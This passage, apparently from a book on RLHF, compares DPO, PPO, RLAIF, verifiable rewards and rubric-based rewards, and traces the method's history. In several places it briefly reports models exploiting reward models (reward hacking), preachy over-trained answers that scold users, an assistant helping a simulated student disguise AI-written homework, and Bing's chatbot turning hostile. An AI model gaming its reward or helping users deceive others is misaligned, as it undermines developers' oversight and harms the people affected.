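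In practice, DPO needs only two large models, the policy and the fixed reference model, while PPO usually needs four. The policy also doesn't have to generate answers during training, which is the slowest part of PPO. But DPO still needs the comparisons.

### One pair of answers

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The table shows three ways the policy might then change.

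| Policy's probability for the preferred answer | For the rejected answer | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The policy has learned the preference in the first row but moved the wrong way in the second. DPO weights each pair by how wrong the policy's implied ranking is, so the next correction is about 1.8 times as strong in the second row as in the first. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

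The third row has the lowest loss, although the preferred answer is half as likely as it was at the start. The loss compares only the two answers with each other. Both became less likely, and the probability they lost went to other answers, which no annotator has seen.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, turn this into a general objection. In their example, a reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and never gives a third. Someone prefers the first answer to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10 percent of the time, the third 90 percent and the second never has the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO would not produce this policy, because its KL penalty applies to every answer the policy writes and rules out any that the reference model never gives. The example is extreme, since real language models give every answer some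 probability, but Xu, Fu and colleagues saw the same drift toward unseen answers when they trained small networks on an artificial task.

### DPO compared with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's did so about 57 percent of the time. People who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. The researchers couldn't properly compare the two methods on dialogue because the PPO model they had downloaded did no better than one without PPO training, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in.

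PPO's results depend heavily on how well researchers tune its many settings, and poor tuning can make it look useless. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, showed this with a 34-billion-parameter model for writing code. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6 percent of introductory programming problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0 percent. With larger batches, rescaled advantages and a reference model updated slowly toward the policy, PPO raised it to 44.4 percent.

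With their better settings, PPO beat DPO in every comparison they ran. In ordinary dialogue, judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, and the rest were ties. On hard competitive programming problems, PPO solved 22.4 percent and DPO none, while the starting model solved 15.2 percent. The algorithms account for only part of that gap, because PPO trained on test results for the model's own programs, while DPO trained on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect programs written by others.

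Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, made a fairer comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 tests. It did better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of data mattered much more. With DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before any preference training.

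By 2026, researchers had published dozens of variations on DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested 20 versions of the loss, including the original, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five runs each. None of the others was significantly better than the original, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. Yet with a 7-billion-parameter model SimPO came first:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
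|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| A version of GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 58.0% | not tested |

These scores are for grade-school math problems, on which five methods at the smaller size were spread across 19.3 points. On harder math problems, the spread was about half a point. The scores also partly depend on whether the model writes its answer in the expected format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7 percent under strict grading and 62.9 percent under lenient grading. Li's main results include neither PPO nor human preferences, so they are better evidence against making small changes to the DPO loss than for choosing a method to train an assistant.

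### Fresh answers and fresh judgments

The original DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of answers, while PPO has the policy generate new ones throughout training. Several teams have therefore asked whether PPO's advantage comes from the algorithm or from the new answers.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta and New York University varied only how often they updated the model writing the training answers to the latest policy. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate reward model scored the answers to ordinary requests, and a program checked the answers to math problems. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad.

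| Training | Math problems solved | Win rate on ordinary requests (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, answers written once | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new copy at every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new copy at every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Using fresh answers made a large difference, and the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning made a smaller one. On the math problems, making a new copy of the model every 100 updates to write the answers worked as well as making one at every update, which makes it easier to write many answers in parallel.

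A fixed reward model or a checking program scored the responses, so none of this required new human judgments, unlike the weekly collection by Bai and colleagues and by Meta. The result is slightly puzzling when the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as DPO, because that model then contains no additional information about what people want.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They gave offline and repeated DPO the same starting data, labeled by a "gold" reward model that stood in for people, and repeated DPO still did better. They found that a separate reward model judged newly written answers more accurately than the reward implied by a DPO policy trained on the same comparisons. They then trained a policy offline on the reward model's probabilities as well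 as the original yes-or-no labels. This worked about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42 percent less time. Removing the reward model therefore seems to lose some accuracy. This doesn't contradict the proof that DPO can represent the same rewards, because the proof doesn't cover what a policy learns from limited data.

A Google DeepMind paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers people prefer but worse at writing good answers, while online training did the reverse. The coverage and quality of the offline data could not by themselves explain the performance gap between the two kinds of training.

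Training on fresh answers doesn't always help. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained models in several languages, offline DPO improved the score by about 0.6 and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than about 0.2 from the baseline. The paper attributes this to online training giving the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's errors. This is another case of over-optimization, which more answers can't fix unless the reward model is also corrected.

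### A model in place of the annotator

DPO leaves the annotators where they were. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, replaced them for judgments of harm. Human guidance on harmlessness came from 16 short principles and a few worked examples. Training had two stages, the first of them supervised:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior. In one example, someone asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
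2. The model receives a randomly chosen principle and an instruction to criticize its answer. It points out that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the harm. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for four revisions in all.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The reinforcement learning stage then follows the usual method, with a different judge:

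1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A second model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. It answers a multiple-choice question about which is better.
3. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. A label might be 80 percent for one answer and 20 percent for the other.
4. Anthropic trains a reward model on these labels and human comparisons together, then trains the policy against it.

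The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human ones for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40 percent of the comparisons. The new method also depended on RLHF to train the helpful model that wrote the criticisms.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The annotators who produced the older human labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. The result may therefore owe as much to a better definition of harmlessness as to the switch from human to AI labels.

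AI labels also made it easier to improve the definition. When the assistant became too harsh, Anthropic could rewrite a principle and generate new labels without retraining human labelers. But AI labels didn't prevent over-optimization. With too much training, the model scolded people or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF more directly, by training policies on the same tasks with AI or human labels. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised model 71 percent of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73 percent. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 percent. In the harmlessness task, people judged 88 percent of answers harmless from the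 policy trained on AI labels, and 76 percent from the one trained on human labels. In most of these experiments the model that supplied the AI labels was much larger than the policy, so the policy may have gained from a stronger model's knowledge. But AI labels also improved on supervised fine-tuning when the labeling model was no larger than the policy.

Among Ivison and colleagues' datasets, the best one labeled by a model also gave a higher average score (61.0) than the best one labeled by people (58.1). But the datasets differ in much more than who labeled them. For instance, votes from volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing assistants, reduced the safety score from 91.8 to as low as 58.1, probably because the volunteers liked answers that a paid annotator with safety guidelines would have rejected. Asking people careful questions also helped. About 9,300 examples with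 separate human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness were as useful as 158,530 simple choices between answers.

On these tasks, AI labels are often as useful as the human labels that developers can afford. This doesn't establish that AI labels reflect what people want, because in several of these cases the judging models had been trained on human feedback, and a language model did some of the final grading.

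### Rewards that a program can check

Math answers can be checked against a known solution and programs can be run against tests, so neither needs a human or AI judge. Xu and colleagues trained their coding model with PPO, giving it 10 points if its program passed every test and zero otherwise. In November 2024, the Allen Institute's *Tülu 3* gave this approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute first trained its model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then used PPO with automatic checks for math answers and for instructions a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs.

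The idea is older than the name, since reinforcement learning normally used automatic rewards before RLHF. By 2024, the policy had changed to a pretrained language model, which can already solve some of the problems by luck or skill and so can learn from a reward for the final answer alone.

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in early 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It removes PPO's value function. The policy writes a group of $N$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

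$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so before that division the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes every word of the correct answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, even if a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning models, but adds that developers can tune many of these algorithms to fit a given task.

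DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the policy could exploit them during long training.

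R1-Zero's answers, however, were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore added supervised fine-tuning when training the main R1 model and brought back reward models for general requests. According to the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, the helpfulness reward model was trained on about 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

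Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model with both kinds of reward. Every batch mixed math problems, scored by automatic checks, with ordinary requests, scored by a reward model. The model did better on average than models trained on either kind of task alone, and better on ordinary requests than a model trained only on those requests.

### Rubrics and judges that write

Most requests fall between a math problem and a matter of taste. A good answer to a medical question should mention certain facts and avoid certain mistakes, but no program can recognize them by matching text. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers at Scale AI gave a language model a checklist for each prompt and had it decide which items an answer met. If item $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

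$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and third items gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. DeepMind used a similar idea for Sparrow in 2022, but with the same 23 rules for every conversation. A rubric written for each prompt can be much more specific.

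Rubrics show why an answer scored well, which a single learned number doesn't. Like Sparrow's rules, though, they cover only what is on the list, and someone has to write them. Scale AI's researchers had a language model write them using reference answers. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians contributed to more than 48,000 criteria. Such expert labor may now be replacing some of the comparisons that developers used to buy.

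Other developers have kept the reward model but have it write out its reasoning before giving a score. Google DeepMind's *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained models to explain whether a solution is correct before scoring it. In 2025 DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published a reward model that writes its own principles for each question, criticizes the answers and then scores them. It can do this several times and combine the results, so a developer can use more computing for harder judgments.

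In 2022, Anthropic had found that a feedback model that wrote out its reasoning step by step usually gave one option a probability near 100 percent, even when the choice was close. Training on these labels made the assistant's answers extreme. Anthropic got better results by limiting every probability to between 40 and 60 percent, which kept the direction of each judgment but removed nearly all of its confidence.

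### Learning from ordinary replies

Users also judge answers without meaning to when they repeat a question, correct a mistake or complain. For a long time, developers of assistants made little use of these replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns them into a training signal. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers in a full sentence, and the user repeats the request.

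The program then calculates the probability of each word in the original answer twice, once as the model first saw the question and once with the user's complaint $o$ added. The signal for word $y_i$ is

$$\ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. Suppose the word after "YES" had a probability of 0.30 at first and 0.01 once the model has read the complaint. The signal is $\ln(0.01/0.30)$, or about −3.4, so training makes that word less likely. The signal for "YES" itself would be close to zero. A thumbs-down would have marked the whole answer as bad, including the part that was fine. The method relies on the model understanding the complaint well enough to know what it should have written.

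Researchers at Princeton University use a similar calculation in OpenClaw-RL, a system that trains an assistant while people are using it. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, a model first condenses the user's reply into a hint of one to three sentences. A second method rates each answer good, bad or neutral. After eight training steps, the two methods together raised a personalization score from 0.17 to 0.76, while either alone reached only 0.25.

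A language model played the users in these personalization tests, so they don't show how well learning from real people's replies would work. Real users may say nothing when they are satisfied, as Cobot's did, or leave when they aren't. The approach is also limited because a user's replies teach a model what that user wants, which was a problem with the thumbs data for GPT-4o too. One simulated user, for example, was a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and the assistant learned to provide it.

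### Where people still compare answers

A developer in 2026 can train an assistant without collecting new human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, still includes a stage called RLHF for "open-ended quality, where no deterministic verifier exists". This stage takes its prompts from the dataset Anthropic published in 2022 but doesn't train on the human choices. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores every answer, and a penalty lowers the positive scores of answers that are too long. The developers also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied collection, but the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably, and the policy became worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

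Human judgments reach *Rufus-Air* indirectly, through its reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. People checked some of the preference labels for that model, and the results guided language models in labeling millions more. The policy therefore learns from a reward model trained largely on other models' judgments, though the standard for those judgments originally came from people.

The largest companies disclose less. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among its methods. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions data from users and human trainers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a greater focus on verifiable and model-generated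 rewards.

These documents show that Anthropic was still using human feedback in late 2025 and that models now do some of the ranking. They don't give the number of human comparisons, their share of the training signal or the kinds of request those comparisons cover. People may still set the standard for tone and judgment while models and programs handle the rest, or they may now mostly write rubrics and check the AI judges. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually specific because it identifies one human signal that probably changed ChatGPT's behavior.

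## Who invented it and who scaled it

Writers on RLHF disagree about when it began. One academic survey starts in 2011, with two papers at the ECML PKDD conference. Many popular explanations start in 2017, when researchers used a version of the method to train agents to play Atari games. There is also a good case for 2019, when OpenAI used it to train a large language model.

### The case for 2011

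In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues write that RLHF "in its modern guise" has its origin in preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour's and Cheng's groups introduced in 2011. Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, also co-wrote Cheng's paper, so he has a stake in this account.

The claim holds up well for the other 2011 paper, in which Akrour and colleagues already had the full training loop. Replacing their histogram with a neural network and their evolutionary search with a policy gradient algorithm gives something close to the 2017 system.

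Cheng's paper is a weaker candidate, because it compared single actions and learned no reward function. Its successor may instead be DPO. In his lecture *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) groups his own 2014 work with the 2017 paper, because both learn a reward and then use reinforcement learning. He groups the German team's 2012 article with DPO, because both go from preferences to a policy without a separate reward. The second pairing is loose, because Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective with a KL penalty, which the German team did not use.

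Akrour and Hüllermeier both gain from an early date, but Christiano and colleagues also support one, against their own interest. They wrote in 2017 that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" Wilson's. They said their "key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". In its blog post, OpenAI likewise linked to earlier research on human feedback and added, "but we've scaled up the approach". Researchers usually have good reason to stress what is new in their work, so these statements are strong evidence for the early date.

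They made one mistake about their predecessors, saying that Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers assumed a reward that was linear in "hand-coded features". The 2012 reward was linear, but the program built its own features, an approach that Akrour and colleagues said "does not require any domain knowledge". The mistake makes the step from 2012 to 2017 look slightly larger than it was.

### What was new in 2017

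Outcome School's online tutorial *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* calls the 2017 paper "the origin of RLHF". Bergmann's explainer for IBM, *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, also introduces the method through that paper. The first six entries in Rifaki's Stanford *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List* date from 2017 or later. In a 2026 lecture, Lambert moves from TAMER in 2008 to the 2017 paper.

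None of these sources gives a reason for the 2017 date, but there is a good one. Inventing a method includes showing that it works, and most earlier preference experiments had used simulated experts. That year, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made thousands of comparisons, and the researchers trained the backflip using their own judgments. Akrour himself describes the 2017 paper as one of the first deep-learning versions of the method and notes its large study with non-expert users.

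Earlier studies had also used human judges. Akrour's group had tested a later version of its method with a human expert and studied the expert's mistakes, and Daniel and colleagues had trained a grasping robot on human ratings in 2014. The 2017 paper was the first to use human judges on tasks this difficult and with this many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues claimed only "the first evidence that these techniques can be economically scaled up" to the best reinforcement learning systems of the time.

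### A separate recipe for language

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained language model. They trained the reward model on people's choices among whole passages, and trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty. This combination was an invention in the sense that it was new, it worked on at least the style tasks, and developers of commercial assistants later adopted most of it.

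Extending the method from Atari games to language took about two years. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that he tried a language version in mid-2017 with help from Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. They used LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and the results did not look promising enough to continue. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but the paper appeared in September 2019, when OpenAI already had GPT-2. The delay suggests that the method needed a better language model, though it also needed new software, which Christiano says took significant work.

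Two other projects weaken the case that OpenAI invented RLHF in 2019. Jaques and colleagues had already used a KL penalty when training a model to write melodies, and Böhm's group in Darmstadt published a summarizer trained on a learned reward in the same month as Ziegler's paper from OpenAI. OpenAI differed mainly in training an entire large language model this way.

InstructGPT has a weaker claim to be a further invention. Lambert and colleagues describe Ziegler's paper as the initial work on language models, and say that InstructGPT and *WebGPT* came "primarily from scaling the initial model and human datasets". This is a little harsh, because Ouyang and colleagues also had to change the loss so that rankings didn't cause overfitting, and mix in pretraining data to recover lost skills. Still, these changes fixed problems in an existing method.

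### Where the parts came from

The table gives the earliest known work for each part. Older examples may exist in fields that nobody has connected with RLHF.

| Part | First known work | Setting | Who made it large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of whole behaviors | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Simulated robots | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
| A reward learned from a person and then maximized | Abbeel and Ng, 2004, from demonstrations; Akrour and colleagues, 2011, from comparisons | Simulated driving; simulated robots | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
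| Short clips | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain Car, a bicycle and a gymnast, all simulated | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
| Questions chosen by the program | Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007; for behavior, Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Computer graphics; simulated control tasks | Christiano and colleagues, 2017, in a simpler form that their successors dropped |
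| A neural network fitted to comparisons | Tesauro, 1988 | Backgammon | Burges and colleagues, 2005, for search; Christiano and colleagues, 2017, for behavior |
| KL penalty | Todorov, from 2007; for sequences, Jaques and colleagues, 2016 | Control problems; melodies | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |
| Use on text | Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012 | Choosing turns in a conversation | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
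| General assistant | Askell and colleagues, 2021, without reinforcement learning; Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, with it | Text requests of all kinds | OpenAI, with ChatGPT, 2022 |

Universities and companies both worked on the method from the start, usually with small experiments. Tesauro worked at IBM, and Meguro, who co-wrote the 2012 dialogue paper, worked at NTT. The last column is less mixed because OpenAI researchers took part in nearly every step that scaled up RLHF.

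### Whether scaling was a discovery

People who consider the 2017 paper an invention can point to three features that made the method work at a larger scale: short clips, comparisons collected throughout training, and an ensemble of reward models. These features have quite different histories.

Wilson had already used short clips, but they save substantial time only when an experiment needs many comparisons. If a clip takes 4 seconds to judge and a full run takes 40, then 15 comparisons take one minute with clips and ten with full runs, while 5,500 take about 6 hours with clips and 61 with full runs. Christiano and colleagues report that they collected roughly 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour had, using less than ten times as much human time.

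Akrour's method also collected judgments throughout training, and there was little reason to test what would happen without them. Christiano and colleagues ran that test in 2017 and got the endless Pong rallies. Discovering why this existing feature mattered was a real scientific result.

The ensemble has the weakest claim. In his lecture, Akrour lists it among the "main concessions" that allowed the method to use deep networks. He questions whether three networks trained on the same data can capture uncertainty about the reward. Each network had its own random sample of the comparisons, so the networks differed somewhat more than he suggests. He also cites work from 2024 that got better results with a single reward model by asking random questions about only the policy's latest behavior.

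Scaling also meant asking people more questions. Akrour says that deep methods need more than 500 human judgments, orders of magnitude more than the older methods that designed their questions carefully. That is a problem for his current project, which plans planting, watering and fertilizing to suit a farmer's preferences, because few farmers would answer 500 questions. Pooling several people's answers, as in 2017, wouldn't help, because the plan is supposed to suit one person.

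The 2017 researchers gave up much of the older method's efficiency to gain a reward model that could learn from images. That was a good trade for Atari, where judgments were quick and cheap. The change required new algorithms and new findings, so it was more than scaling, but it kept the same basic loop and so isn't evidence of a separate invention.

### Why readers stop at 2017

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently, because researchers of the same period share problems and tools. The history of RLHF includes three near matches. In 2011, two groups at the same conference proposed learning from preferences. *Deep TAMER* followed the 2017 paper by three months, and Böhm's and Ziegler's papers appeared in the same month. The methods in each pair differed, but the similar timing suggests that the field was ready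 for them.

Merton also described how credit tends to go to researchers who are already famous, which he called the Matthew effect. This may have contributed here, since OpenAI and DeepMind were much better known than a Paris group working on swarm robots. But the 2017 paper's method also solved much harder tasks, and the paper would probably have received more attention whoever wrote it, so the uneven credit alone isn't enough to determine how much fame contributed.

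Another of Merton's ideas, the "palimpsestic syndrome", fits better. It means crediting an idea to the author in whose work one first came across it. Christiano and colleagues cited Akrour, Wilson, Fürnkranz and many others near the start of their 2017 paper. If a later writer cites only that paper, the earlier researchers lose credit even though nobody concealed their work.

Citation habits make this gap more likely. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Janvijay Singh and colleagues studied about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62 percent of the works these papers cited came from the previous five years, and about 17 percent were more than ten years old. When InstructGPT appeared in 2022, the 2017 paper was five years old and the first preference-based papers were eleven. This pattern can't explain any one author's choice of references.

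Commercial success has a similar effect. The economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention from innovation, which he defined as putting something new to economic use. ChatGPT was an innovation in this sense, and it led many people to ask where its training method came from. The trail of published work runs back through InstructGPT and the summarization work to the 2017 paper, all of which had OpenAI authors. The research in Paris is one step further back.

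### Could a university have done it?

A university laboratory could have paid for the 2017 experiments, even with failed attempts and salaries, which would have added considerably to the total. At the paper's own prices for computing and labor, one human-trained run on each of the seven Atari games would cost about $430. To test what each part of the method contributed, the researchers ran five variants on the seven games, usually three times each. Those 105 runs would add about $2,600.

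Universities had much of the expertise too. TRPO, the algorithm that trained the simulated robots, came from the University of California, Berkeley. But the people who knew most about learning from preferences had other goals. In her 2013 slides, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag places the Paris group's work beside Symbrion, a European swarm-robotics project, and describes the aim as training a "resource-bounded robot". Such a robot can't carry a large neural network, and its designer has limited time to judge it. Akrour finished his doctorate in 2014 and then spent more than six years in Darmstadt working mainly on other questions in reinforcement learning and robotics.

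At OpenAI, Christiano wanted a method that would work on the most capable systems. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training with expensive human judgments was impractical. He considered simulating the judgments, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using people would be more convincing. This is one participant's memory, but it fits the published record, where academics had worked hard to reduce the number of questions they asked people to a few dozen. The main thing universities lacked in 2017 was a reason to ask thousands.

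By 2022 universities were in a very different position. The table gives the estimated cost of renting the computing for the largest InstructGPT model, assuming that a GPU sustains a tenth of a petaflop per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | $1.75 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | $2,400 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | $29,000 |

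Human work would cost more than the last two stages. The 5,000 hours behind *WebGPT*, for example, would cost $100,000 at $20 an hour. A well-funded research group could perhaps have raised that, but it would have had much more trouble getting the base model and the real customers' requests.

Public research could produce a base model of that size only with exceptional effort. According to the foreword of Lambert's book, a coalition of hundreds of researchers built BLOOM, a fully open language model finished in 2022. BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3 and came two years later.

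Events after Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023 support this explanation. By May, a Stanford team had used it to compare PPO with other methods in *AlpacaFarm*, and another Stanford team had published DPO, which it tested on smaller open models. Universities contributed quickly once someone else had supplied the base model. The new models were not the only cause, because universities also knew by then that the method was worth studying.

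Few universities could supply such a model themselves. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to industry. Human data has since become a second barrier. The $500,000 contract in Lambert's example costs several times the estimate for all of *WebGPT*'s human work.

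### Would it have happened anyway?

Credit also depends on what would have happened without the people who receive it. Christiano argued about this with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, in the discussion below Christiano's 2023 essay. Habryka thought the OpenAI work had made a large difference. He pointed out that no other laboratory focused on building more capable AI had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that someone was bound to do it. He believed John Schulman's team, which he credited with ChatGPT, would have found this method or something equally good.

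Schulman is a poor test of that claim because he wasn't an outsider. He had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and Christiano in 2016. DeepMind's Sparrow also had a link to OpenAI, since Geoffrey Irving, one of its authors, had started OpenAI's language team in 2018 before moving to DeepMind. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. Amodei and Tom Brown, another author of the 2017 paper, helped found Anthropic. The early RLHF assistants at all three companies therefore came partly from the same small group of people.

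University research provides better evidence for Christiano's view. By 2018 and 2019, teams in Darmstadt and Heidelberg were training language systems on rewards learned from human judgments, without anyone from that circle. The idea would therefore very likely have reached language models anyway. But these teams worked on translation and summaries with much smaller models, so their work doesn't show that anyone would have turned the idea into a general assistant by 2022.

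Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much credit RLHF deserves for ChatGPT. Christiano, whom popular accounts often name as RLHF's inventor, gave it only modest credit. He thought that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the chat format and easy access mattered more. In reply, Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile to some users in February 2023, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. The example is weak evidence, because his claim about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot rested on an outsider's guess.

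### Credit after 2022

We can argue about who was first up to 2022 because companies published so much. In its papers from 2017 to 2022, OpenAI described its algorithms, the number of human judgments it used and many of its failures. The record still had gaps. Lambert and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although these models determine what a system learns to value.

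Companies have published much less since. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving details of the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report. According to the foreword to Lambert's book, a technique often becomes routine at a few companies and gets a paragraph in a paper, and a year later another team spends four months working out what someone could have explained in an afternoon.

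The team that publishes a method may receive the credit for it, even if another team used it first. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that it said had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method. Two months later, the Allen Institute named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed recipe. OpenAI may well have used such rewards first, but outsiders can't confirm this, and other researchers can only build on what the Allen Institute and DeepSeek published.
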